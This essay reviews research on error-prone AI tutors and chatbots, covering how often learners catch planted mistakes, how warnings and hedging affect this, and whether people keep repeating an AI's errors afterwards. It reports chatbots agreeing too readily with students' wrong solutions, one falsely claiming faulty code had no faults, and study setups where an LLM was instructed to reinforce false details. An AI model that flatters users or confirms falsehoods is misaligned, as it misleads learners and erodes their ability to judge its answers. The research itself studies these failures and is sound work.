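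In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) compared two ways of teaching decimals to middle school students. Some students corrected wrong solutions and explained them, while others solved problems and explained their solutions. The students who corrected mistakes did better on a delayed test and were better at judging whether an answer was right, but they liked the lessons less.

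Other studies have been less encouraging. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, adding erroneous examples to the fractions problems that undergraduates practised with a tutoring program didn't help. In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving, and found a small average benefit of about 0.14 SD. The benefit was larger when students had to explain the mistake or received an explanation of it.

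Students also need to know that there is a mistake. In a 2007 study of probability problems, Große and Renkl found that beginners did significantly better when the researchers highlighted the errors, while advanced students gained nothing, presumably because they could find the errors themselves. Große and Renkl also found that students who knew little learned more from correct examples alone, while those who knew more did better with a mixture of correct and wrong ones.

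Later research mostly agrees. Wesenberg and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which erroneous examples helped only students with more prior knowledge, and a 2014 study with a similar pattern, though that one compared only the top and bottom quarters of its students. Barbieri and Booth (2016) found the reverse, with the benefit going to students who knew less. Their comparison group combined students who had studied correct examples with students who had only solved problems, so it's hard to say whether erroneous examples were better than correct examples, problem-solving alone, or both. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning* summarises a 2025 review of 40 studies, which found that the benefits depend strongly on prompts, feedback, the difficulty of the task and what the student already knows.

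In their own experiment, Wesenberg and colleagues taught 83 university students Vedic mathematics, a set of techniques for mental arithmetic, using one correct and one incorrect example. Seeing the incorrect example first didn't change how much students learned, but it helped them judge more accurately how well they had done. That could matter for AI tutors, because the Turkish students who used GPT Base did worse in the exam without realising it.

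When a chatbot makes a mistake by accident, usually nobody tells the student that the solution is wrong, the mistake may not be one the student was likely to make, and no correct solution follows. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, learners had to find the mistakes themselves. Judging by the research on erroneous examples, this should work for students who already know a good deal and fail for beginners.

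### Obvious mistakes and an immediate test

Steinbach and colleagues' result has other possible explanations. Every message to the always-wrong group contained a mistake, but a message could still be mostly right. A solution to 5y + 3 = 10y − 4 that ends in −1/5 shows the student how to collect the y terms on one side and the numbers on the other. A student who picked up that method and got the sign right would have learned algebra from the wrong solution without noticing the mistake. Steinbach and colleagues call for research that separates types of error, which would help to settle whether this happened.

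The extra time could also have helped, whatever the feedback contained. The experiment had no group that spent longer on the problems without feedback, so it can't separate the benefit of thinking about wrong feedback from that of spending more time.

The tests before and after used the same questions, which raises scores even without teaching. In Pardos and Bhandari's easiest lesson, the group without hints gained almost 23 points, probably because some people remembered their school algebra once they started. Steinbach and colleagues controlled for this by including a group that got no feedback. But repeating a question tests whether a learner can now answer it, which is a narrower skill than solving a new problem of the same kind.

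An immediate test doesn't measure later effects, which could be good or bad. Adams and colleagues' students showed their advantage on a delayed test, so the benefits of catching mistakes may outlast the lesson. But a learner might remember a wrong method after forgetting that they had rejected it.

Mistakes in maths are also unusually easy to catch. Putting −1/5 back into 5y + 3 = 10y − 4 gives 2 on one side and −6 on the other, so a learner who knows how to check can spot the error in a few seconds. In Pardos and Bhandari's experiment, the software also told learners whether each answer was right. If Steinbach and colleagues' platform did the same, anyone who typed in an answer from the wrong feedback would have seen that it was marked wrong. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a historical event, or the difference between two statistical tests, has no such check. *Individual Differences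 in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* makes a similar point, that erroneous examples work in well-structured subjects such as maths and physics when learners have suitable knowledge.

Some researchers hope that a warning can replace the obvious mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) take Steinbach and colleagues' result as evidence that the effect of errors depends on how learners engage with them. In their study, *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, 252 seventh-grade students in Tokyo practised pairs of equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some students saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes, while others saw one that only asked them to read carefully. Maddox's hints were all hand-written and contained no errors.

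The warned students asked for more hints, about 1.1 per step compared with 0.75, but they didn't make significantly fewer mistakes or spend significantly more time on each step. Asking an unreliable tutor for more hints is an odd way to check its work, and Nagashima and colleagues acknowledge that it might be a sign of overusing help. The researchers couldn't say whether the warned students learned more, because cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test.

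In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, the always-wrong group could have noticed within a few messages that its feedback was unreliable. Mistakes are harder to notice when most of a tutor's replies are right. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, got the opposite result with errors planted in a chatbot for open-ended study. At the 7% error rate that Herklotz and colleagues found in Munich, a student would read about 13 correct messages, on average, before the first one with a mistake, and by then would have good reason to trust the tutor.

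## A statistics chatbot with planted mistakes, and attempts to help learners catch them

Li, Song, Sundaram and Karahalios built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about each topic. They put it on a site resembling the online course platform Coursera. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and other adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They could also use an online textbook and a search engine, much as they might at home. Every reply had a button below it for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage people to use it.

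On average, a learner had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from the university where Li teaches. Learners who met errors got 25 to 30% of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for a control group whose chatbot made no errors.

Steinbach and colleagues found what looks like the reverse in maths, where people whose feedback always contained a mistake still improved. Both results could be true, because their study compared test scores before and after practice, while these percentages are practice scores, which people earned with the faulty chatbot still open.

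### What the two figures measure

To report an error, a learner has to doubt the reply enough to check it, recognise what is wrong, and then press the button. If learners check half of the wrong replies, recognise the error in 40% of those, and report three quarters of the errors they recognise, they will notice 20% of all the errors but report 15%. The real proportions are unknown, so 15% is best read as a lower limit on the share of errors these learners noticed.

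The bonus probably led people to report most of the errors they noticed. It may also have made them more watchful than they would be at home, where they aren't paid to find mistakes or reminded of possible ones by a reporting button under each reply. People could therefore catch fewer errors in ordinary use than in the experiment.

The practice scores suggest that some people avoided an error without reporting it. If those who reported an error had done as well as the control group, and everyone else had copied the mistake, accuracy would have been about 9%. It was 25 to 30%, so roughly one in five of the people who reported nothing must have answered correctly. They might have spotted the error and not bothered to report it, trusted the textbook more, never asked the chatbot about that point, or guessed.

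A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, the share of correct replies that people report. A learner who reported every reply would catch every error without being any better at telling right from wrong.

The drop of 30 to 40 points in accuracy shows that people used the wrong information, but not that they learned it. In the Turkish trial, wrong replies lowered students' marks far more in practice than in the exam, and copying could have produced much of the drop in statistics too. But Li and colleagues concluded that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and lowered self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task. Errors people hadn't noticed could have made them less confident if they saw their answers marked wrong and blamed themselves.

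The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that it did not fully randomise who was in each group. The researchers analysed the results with Bayesian causal inference, which involves setting out which factors could influence which, starting with a range of plausible sizes for each effect, and narrowing that range with the data. This method can adjust for differences between people that the researchers measured, such as prior knowledge, but not for those they didn't, such as patience. An unmeasured difference would have to be very large to explain a gap of 30 points or more, but it could more easily distort the smaller differences between groups of learners.

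### Why the errors got through

In surveys and interviews, some participants said they checked replies only when the chatbot contradicted what they already thought. Li told Stevens News that this approach may not work for people whose prior knowledge is limited or wrong.

A p-value of 0.03 in a drug trial means that if the drug did nothing, results at least this strong would occur about 3% of the time. If a chatbot instead says there is a 3% chance that the drug does nothing, a student who knows the definition will stop and check. A beginner has no prior belief that conflicts with the chatbot's explanation, and a student who already holds this common misconception will feel reassured, so neither has a reason to look up the correct definition in the textbook.

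Other participants felt that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them, and accepted its answers without checking. Li attributes this partly to how eloquent and confident chatbots sound. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. This fits the view of Herklotz and colleagues that convincing but wrong explanations do more lasting harm than obvious mistakes.

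*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on people using a chatbot to look up information, found that those who trusted it more did worse when its answer was wrong but better when it was right. Distrusting everything would therefore not solve the problem. Digital literacy and scepticism about the chatbot's abilities both helped people overcome wrong answers. People who rated themselves as more familiar with the topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, apparently because they misjudged how much they knew. Li's participants would have had the same difficulty if they used their own sense of the subject to decide what to check.

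Checking also takes effort. In their follow-up experiment, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) list three reasons why learners miss errors: they trust the chatbot too much, they have too much to take in at once, and they put short-term gains first. Putting short-term gains first can be sensible in the moment. At the Munich error rate of 7%, a student who spent two minutes checking every reply would need nearly half an hour to find each error, even if they recognised every one, and most students with a worksheet to finish won't do that.

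Even an automatic check doesn't always help. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes students who had a test runner, a program that shows whether code works. One student repeatedly asked a chatbot to fix faulty code. It failed each time and eventually told the student that the code had no faults, so the exercise had no solution. Other students got replies that contradicted the test runner, and one had to choose between an error message they couldn't understand and a chatbot's claim that the error was gone. A beginner in that position knows that something is wrong but not whether the fault lies in the code, the exercise or the chatbot.

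### Who reported fewer errors, and who lost more marks

According to Stevens News, people with less experience of chatbots and people who weren't native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell further for two other groups, women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics.

Prior knowledge is the easiest of these factors to explain, since people who knew some statistics could notice a contradiction or answer without the chatbot. People new to chatbots may not have expected a fluent reply to be false. Non-native speakers had to follow both the statistics and the English, which would leave less attention for checking. They may also have noticed errors but hesitated to report them in case they had misread the sentence. If so, their low reporting rate would make it look as if they missed more errors than they did.

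The result for women has no obvious explanation, and other studies don't show the same pattern. With 177 people divided by sex, language, chatbot experience and prior knowledge, some differences could be due to chance or to something else that varied between the groups. Li thinks some groups may need extra support, based on why they struggle. For now, it makes more sense to study these groups than to design different chatbots for them.

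### Children who judged a robot's answers

Primary school children did much better when researchers asked them to look for mistakes. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong* (2024), Helal, Holthaus and colleagues brought Pepper, a talking robot, to 77 pupils aged roughly 7 to 11 at a school in Hatfield, England. The robot gave answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated to 29 questions from the Year 3 maths curriculum. The model had made mistakes on 13 of them, and in four of those, only the explanation was wrong.

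In each session, the robot answered 20 questions, half of them correctly. The children wrote down their own answer to each question, heard the robot's, and rated it on a scale of five faces. When the robot was wrong, it apologised and gave the correct answer, and a researcher talked it over with the class. The children rated 72% of wrong answers as wrong and about 77% of correct answers as correct.

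These averages hide how much depended on the children's own answers. The table uses the published counts and leaves out the partly correct replies.

| Child's own answer | Called the robot wrong when it was wrong | Called the robot wrong when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 81% | 4% |
| Wrong | 64% | 44% |

Children who had solved the problem could tell the robot's right answers from its wrong ones very well. Those who hadn't solved it rejected 64% of its wrong answers, but also 44% of its right ones. Many of them were probably just comparing the robot's answer with their own. When both answers were wrong in different ways, these children were right to reject the robot's answer, but only by luck.

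Older pupils were no better at catching wrong answers, although the questions came from the Year 3 curriculum. Pupils in Years 3, 4 and 5 all caught between 71% and 73% of them. Helal and colleagues suggest that the robot may have distracted the older pupils, or that their current lessons covered different material.

The girls and boys recognized about the same share of wrong answers (72% and 73%). The girls accepted a smaller share of wrong answers as right (10% against 19%) because they more often said they were undecided. They also rejected a smaller share of correct answers. This doesn't directly contradict Li's result for women, since Li measured scores and this study measured judgments, but it suggests that women's larger losses don't come from a general weakness at judging an AI's answers.

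The 72% doesn't mean that children are better than adults at catching errors, because their task was much easier than the one Li's participants had. The robot was wrong half the time, its errors were in simple maths, and the children had to judge each answer after giving their own. They also learned within a few questions that the robot made mistakes. Up to 20 children sat together, so they may have influenced each other's ratings.

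In a study in Tanzania, a robot contradicted children after it had earned their trust. Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Tutors or Peers?*, gave 54 pupils, averaging nearly 13 years old, one-to-one sessions in Swahili with a small robot that used GPT-4. The robot played a teacher for half of them and a fellow pupil for the other half. It helped with five hard word problems from past national exams, using correct solutions the researchers had supplied. For four easy sums, the researchers programmed it to disagree with whatever the pupil said. If a pupil said that 8 + 2 was 10, the robot said it was 16, because two eights make 16.

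Almost all the pupils (94%) had answered four similar sums correctly beforehand. Yet 13 of the 54 (24%) replaced at least one correct answer with the robot's wrong one. They explained that they set their doubts aside because the robot had just helped them solve much harder problems. One pupil had noticed that the robot praised correct answers and corrected only wrong ones, so they concluded that any answer it corrected must be wrong.

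Rutatola and colleagues report that these pupils changed their answers even though they realised the robot was wrong. They probably didn't come to believe that 8 + 2 is 16, then, and would probably have answered correctly on a test without the robot. But on a hard exam problem, a pupil doesn't have that certainty. Three of the four teachers in the study thought that pupils could correct the robot only on problems they already knew how to solve, and the fourth thought that they wouldn't correct it at all.

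Most pupils held on to their answers, and some thought that the robot was testing them. The robot misled children about equally often as a fellow pupil and as a teacher, with 14 answers going from right to wrong in the "pupil" group and 12 in the "teacher" group, out of 108 in each. The researchers conclude that it was more persuasive as a pupil, because 93% of the changed answers in that group went from right to wrong, against 57% in the teacher group, but the two groups changed different numbers of answers. Many children also thought the "pupil" was a teacher because it knew so much.

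### How students say they spot mistakes

University students report checking AI replies with methods that vary a lot in usefulness. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students to describe mistakes they had seen and how they identify them. Just over half of the 96 usable comments about identifying mistakes described judging the reply itself, such as noticing that it made no sense, was too general or went on too long. One student looked for answers that seemed far from what they expected, even on problems they couldn't solve.

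The other 46% of comments described checking the reply. In most of these, students compared it with lecture slides, textbooks or other sources, or ran the code. In the rest, about 13 comments, students went back to the same AI to repeat the question, request sources or ask how confident it was. So only about a third of all the comments described a check against something other than the student's own judgment or the AI itself.

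Asking the model again works like a small version of Pardos and Bhandari's vote. It can expose scattered mistakes, but a mistake the model repeats will leave the student more confident in it. Asking for sources can also fail. Nearly a quarter of the comments about the problems themselves concerned sources that were wrong or didn't exist.

Some students had also noticed that models agreed with them too readily. When one student gave a model a solution containing a mistake, the model reworked the problem the student's way. A student who tests a reply by asking "isn't it this instead?" may therefore get agreement even when they are wrong.

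Many of the students thought of an AI as a search engine that makes something up when it can't find an answer in its "database". A student who believes this might expect mistakes only on obscure topics, and so trust a reply about a common topic like the p-value. The students in the survey reported their own behavior, and they may check less often than they remember. Li's participants had a textbook, a search engine and a bonus, and still reported few errors.

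### Shorter replies and constant hedging

In the 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues changed the chatbot instead of relying on learners to check more. One version gave shorter replies, and another expressed uncertainty in every reply. The study was again quasi-experimental and took place in a science and maths setting.

Shorter replies made learners better at detecting logical fallacies, where a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning. This is probably because a reader can find a fallacy by reading closely, which is easier when the claim and the reason for it are within a few lines of each other. To catch a false definition, a learner has to look elsewhere, and shorter replies didn't lead people to use other resources more.

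The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made people less likely to adopt its wrong replies, but its effects on learning were mixed. To explain this, Li and colleagues suggest that the warning needed to be more credible and that learners who stopped relying on the chatbot needed to stay engaged in learning.

A constant hedge helps so little because it doesn't show learners which replies are wrong. Suppose a tutor gives 100 replies, all beginning with "I'm not sure", and 7 are wrong. A learner who reacts by ignoring a fifth of the replies at random will avoid one or two errors and lose about 19 correct explanations. Unless they read the textbook instead, they may well learn less.

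Suppose the tutor hedges on 80% of its wrong replies and only 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 replies, about 15 will carry a hedge, and nearly 6 of those will be wrong. A careful learner could realistically check those 15 and catch most of the errors, leaving one or two in the other 85. To hedge this selectively, the tutor needs some way to tell when it is likely to be wrong, such as the size of the winning group in a vote.

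Learners also have to understand that a hedge is information about accuracy, and children may not. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots and chose how confident the chatbots sounded. Those aged 10 to 13 chose more confidence than those aged 14 to 18, although these groups had only 24 and 15 children. Some of the younger children designed chatbots to give wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots worked as intended. Older students tended to connect trust with openness about limits.

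The chatbot-building tool had one setting that controlled how confident its replies sounded, and a separate bar from 0 to 100 that showed how sure the model was of its answer. Ozturk and colleagues wanted children to notice when the two didn't match. The tool also had a button that sent a reply to a second model for checking. This is a more independent check than asking the same model again, though two models can share a misconception.

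### Warnings and practice at finding errors

A general warning is easier to add than any of these changes, and ChatGPT already has one. In the Tokyo experiment, such a warning led students to ask for more hints, but it did not clearly change their mistakes or their time on each step. Nagashima and colleagues showed the warning in a pop-up three times, once before each new method of solving the equations. Both groups saw a pop-up, so the comparison isolates the effect of mentioning mistakes.

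Students may have requested extra hints because they had become more cautious. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made students less sure of themselves, or made them want to clarify guidance they no longer fully trusted.

Warned students made slightly more mistakes per step (0.49 against 0.46) and spent about 18% longer on each step, but both differences were well within chance. Only twelve students in each of the seven classes saw the warning, and judging by the published statistics, the experiment couldn't rule out that it made them spend up to 50% longer on each step. Even a clear increase in time wouldn't show that a warning helps students catch a tutor's errors, because this tutor made none. The researchers also had no learning results to report.

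Students may also stop heeding a warning about a tutor that is nearly always right, since checking its hints and finding nothing wrong gives them less reason to check the next one. By contrast, Rutatola and colleagues worry that students who can't fully trust a tutor may learn less from it.

Teachers could also give students practice with an AI whose mistakes they expect. Columbia University's *Categorizing student-AI interactions with custom chatbots in material and energy balances* describes a "novice" chatbot for a chemical engineering course that makes the kinds of mistakes students make. In autumn 2024, students had nearly 1,000 interactions with it, three quarters of them voluntary. The project studies how students used the chatbot, so it doesn't establish whether they learned more or became better at catching mistakes elsewhere. Research on erroneous examples gives some reason to think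 this practice could help, but students may find it easier to question a novice's mistakes than those of a tutor that sounds like an expert.

Li told Stevens News that chatbots perhaps shouldn't be used when students are first learning a concept, and might be better later, when they know the basics and are preparing for a test. Helal and colleagues similarly recommend that students learn the material before using AI. In her 2025 dissertation, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, which also covers mistakes in automatic grading, Li urges caution and gives guidelines for testing the impact of such tools before students use them.

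Waiting would protect the students who lost the most marks in Li's experiment, but it would also withhold the chatbot when they are most likely to be stuck. Li presents the idea tentatively, based on the finding that prior knowledge limited the damage. A direct test would have to compare students who got the chatbot at the start of a topic with students who got it only for revision.

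## Whether people repeat an AI's mistakes after it is taken away

The learners in Li's first statistics experiment still had the chatbot open when they got the practice problems wrong, but an error does lasting damage only if the student keeps making it after the chatbot is gone. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from a task unlike schoolwork. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images with help from an AI that always made the same mistake. After the AI was switched off, some of them kept making that mistake on their own.

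### Diagnosing an invented disease

Participants played clinicians looking for "Lindsay Syndrome", a disease the researchers made up so that nobody would have prior knowledge of it. Each image was a grid of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. Half the participants learned that a patient had the disease if most of the cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Everyone practised first, and the researchers dropped anyone who couldn't get five out of six images right.

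The "AI" was only a label above the image, "positive" or "negative", which the researchers had chosen in advance. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of the 60 images. The ten images with wrong labels all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of the wrong labels appeared on the first ten images, so people had time to start trusting the labels. The images weren't very hard. People working alone misclassified 5 to 7% of them.

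The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people followed the AI's wrong labels. Students with the AI misclassified 2.2 of the ten images on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online did the same task and then classified 25 more images without help. In the third, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, and half of them did the unaided part first. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three later experiments in which the two researchers tested warnings.

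The table shows how often people misclassified the images that the AI always got wrong. Among AI users, it includes only those who got no warning about AI errors. The comparison group in the last row read a general warning but never used the AI.

| Experiment | With the AI | Afterwards, alone | People without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 33% | 7% |
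| 2026, first | 29% | 19% | n/a |
| 2026, second | about 30% | about 28% | n/a |
| 2026, third | 35% | 24% | 6% |

In every experiment that had a comparison group, people who had used the AI made at least three times as many of these mistakes afterwards as people who hadn't. The share of the effect that remained varied widely. In the second 2023 experiment, the AI raised the error rate by about 29 points while people were using it and by 13 points afterwards, so less than half of the effect remained. In the third experiment, nearly all of it remained.

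The averages probably combine two kinds of people. Scores in the 18% group varied so much that most participants must have made few or none of these mistakes, while a minority repeated the AI's answer nearly every time.

Vicente and Matute also included five new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its mistake, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't. In the third, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7. This suggests that some people had learned a slightly wrong rule and were applying it to new cases, as a student who had absorbed a tutor's error would.

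The researchers also suggest that people who had relied on the labels needed time to start looking carefully again. This explanation fits the second experiment, where errors fell when the AI was turned off, better than the third, where they didn't fall significantly. It doesn't easily explain the results for the evenly split images, because looking carefully can't settle those.

Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to keep people from repeating its errors. Asked afterwards, 58% of AI users in the second experiment and 81% of participants in the third said they had detected errors in its advice. A person can know that an AI is sometimes wrong without knowing which answers to reject.

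The third experiment is also relevant to Li's suggestion that students should learn the basics before using a chatbot. People who first classified 40 images alone made errors on 7% of the critical ones, but this rose to 37% once the AI was introduced, so practice didn't stop them from following it. This group never went back to working alone, so the experiment didn't show whether practice would have protected them later, which matters most for an exam.

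Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people "in the long term". Their data don't establish this, because the unaided images came in the same session as the advice, and a whole session in the 2026 studies took about 14 minutes. Students may be more likely than the participants to repeat an AI's mistakes, because the participants already knew the correct rule and could see the evidence, whereas a student learning a new topic has only the tutor's explanation. But students may also be less likely to repeat them, because the AI in the experiments made the same mistake ten times, and a student who uses a chatbot with scattered errors may meet each one only once.

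Other studies have found similar effects. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment closer to tutoring, in which people identified architectural styles with an AI that explained its answers in words. Incorrect explanations made people worse at the task both while they had the AI and when they worked alone afterwards. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly used biased AI systems became more biased themselves in several kinds of judgement.

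### What a warning changed

In the first 2026 experiment, students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 7% of the critical images after the AI was taken away. The rate was 13% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 19% for students given no figure. A general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations" cut the later error rate from about 28% to 14% in the second experiment and from 24% to 15% in the third.

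Warned people did better than unwarned people after the AI went off in all three experiments, so the warning probably helps a little, but the difference was not significant in the first and third. The third experiment also makes the warning look less useful during the task itself, since warned people copied the AI's mistake almost as often as unwarned people (32% against 35%). The warning had no clear effect on how people classified the evenly split images.

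### Falsehoods slipped into a conversation

Memory researchers have tested whether a chatbot's false statements still affect people after a longer delay. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

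One group answered the questions on a written survey, and another answered them to a chatbot with a fixed script. A third talked to an LLM that the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it, so a person who accepted the car was told they were right and given more invented details. The control group got no questions. Everyone took a memory test immediately and again a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five false details that people "remembered".

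| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| LLM chatbot that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The LLM group's false memories did not fade over a week, and people in this group were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own. The gap in false memories between the groups shrank from about 26 points to about 16, but only because the control group became less accurate. This may have happened because the first memory test mentioned the false details.

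In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 participants each read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, a task closer to studying than watching a video is. Some then read an AI-written summary or discussed the article with GPT-4o, and in half of these cases the AI mixed false points in with the true ones. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, including five about the false points.

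People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the misleading summary did less harm, and that its effect was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A conversation may draw people in more than a summary does, which would be a problem for tutors that teach by dialogue. But the memory test came straight afterwards, so the study did not measure how long the false points last.

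Both experiments tested memory of a video or an article. A student who wrongly recalls that an article gave some figure hasn't necessarily come to believe a false theory. The participants also had no second source to check, and no one contradicted the chatbot during the week in Chan and colleagues' study. Students usually have a textbook, and often a teacher who will cover the same point again.

### Wrong options that come back as answers

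Multiple-choice tests have long exposed students to false statements. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The positive and negative consequences of multiple choice testing*, gave people a multiple-choice test and later a general knowledge test that required written answers. Taking the first test improved performance on the second overall. But the more wrong options people had read, the smaller the benefit, and the more often they later gave a wrong option as their answer, even though the researchers had warned them not to guess.

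A student who wrongly picks Pearson's as the correlation measure for ranked data on a multiple-choice test may, if nobody marks the question, write "Pearson's" in the exam, having forgotten that it was a guess. Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger, in *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions*, trace the harm from multiple-choice tests to students choosing a wrong option and then believing it was correct. That suggests that a chatbot's error would do the most damage to students who accept it and use it in an answer, and less to those who only read it.

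The harm weakens with time but doesn't disappear. *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests* describes an experiment with tests right after study and a week later, in which both the benefits and the harm were smaller after the delay but still present. Feedback also reduces the harm, according to *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008). Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) conclude in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing* that the benefits of testing outweigh the false facts students pick up. The same could be true of AI tutors. A class could improve on average while some students left with particular wrong ideas, which the average score would not show.

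Students might be more likely to retain a chatbot's error than a wrong option on a multiple-choice test, because the chatbot states the error as fact, usually with reasons, rather than as one of several possibilities. People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), so a tutor that repeats an error over several replies may make it more convincing each time.

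People who learn that an answer was wrong are more likely to correct it if they had been confident in it, probably because the surprise makes them pay attention. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. Students who believe a fluent chatbot may be confident in its errors, so a clear correction could work well.

But a correction has to address the specific error. A teacher who doesn't know that GPT-4 told a student that Spearman's correlation works only on continuous variables has no reason to mention it, and in a course as large as the Munich one, students may get no individual feedback except from GPT-4.

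### How long an AI's corrections last

If an accurate AI can change a belief for months, an inaccurate one might do the same. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 adults who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Each person rated how true the myths were from 0 to 100. Some then discussed their strongest myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three rounds, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and the rest chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The table shows the average rating people gave their strongest myth, among those who completed every survey.

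| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI discussed the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

Corbett and Tangen say that the AI's lead over the textbook "diminished by 2 months", when it was no longer statistically significant. But the gap between the averages shrank only from about 10 points right after the session to 9 points at two months.

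The AI's advantage over the unrelated chat shrank from 33 points to 18, mostly because belief in the unrelated-chat group fell. The researchers had picked each person's highest-rated myth, and extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people answer again. Two months after one short conversation, the AI group still kept nearly nine tenths of its original drop in belief.

An AI's errors could last as long as its true corrections, but the comparison is imperfect because what a person reads later will mostly agree with a true correction, while a textbook will sometimes contradict a false one. Corbett and Tangen also describe work on conspiracy theories in which an AI that tried to persuade people without giving evidence had no effect. But a tutor that is wrong about statistics can still give plausible reasons, and a beginner may not be able to tell those from real evidence.

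Even after a good correction, people who had talked to the AI still leaned slightly toward believing their myth two months later, rating it 57 out of 100 on average. They had explained and defended these beliefs, rather than just giving a wrong answer once on a quiz, which may be why the beliefs resisted correction more than hypercorrection would suggest. An error that a student has just picked up from a chatbot should be easier to correct, but one that confirms a misconception the student already had, such as the common misreading of a p-value, could be as hard to correct as the myths.

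People may retain the facts an AI tells them better than the skills it teaches them. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that talking to an AI improved people's judgements of news items by 21% at the time, but their performance on new items without it declined by 15.3% over time. A student who relies on a tutor to check claims could likewise learn correct facts but become worse at spotting false ones.

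### No delayed test of a tutor's errors

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in an AI tutor's replies and then tested days or weeks later whether students still believed them. The Turkish trial and the experiment by Steinbach and colleagues both tested people right after practice.

Such a test would need to record which wrong answers students give. In the Turkish team problem, a student who had absorbed the faulty method would answer 34,650, while a student who was simply lost could write anything. Researchers could separate absorbed errors from general weakness by comparing how often that answer appears among students who saw the error and students who didn't, much as Vicente and Matute did with their ten images. Half of each group could then get a lesson on the point before the final test, because in most schools a teacher eventually covers it.

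## Tutors that misjudge students' own work

Most of the errors described so far were false ideas that came from the AI. A tutor can also leave a student's own wrong idea in place by approving it (false confirmation), or lead them to abandon a right one by marking it wrong (false rejection). A tutor that has the correct answer can still make either mistake, because it has to judge whether the student's own words mean the same thing.

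### A law tutor with the teachers' answers

Alimardani and Jane (2025) report in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* how often a chatbot misjudged students' work in a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia. They ran the chatbot, SmartTest, which was built on GPT-4, in the course's tutorials over five cycles in late 2023. They wrote the questions and hid the answers in the chatbot's instructions, which told it to respond to wrong answers with a hint. Between 26 and 43 students used it in each cycle, for up to ten minutes.

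| Cycle | Type of question | Conversations | Conversations with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem scenario | 39 | 17 (44%) |
| 2 | Problem scenario | 43 | 23 (54%) |
| 3 | Problem scenario | 38 | 15 (39%) |
| 4 | Short answers | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| 5 | Short answers | 32 | 2 (6%) |

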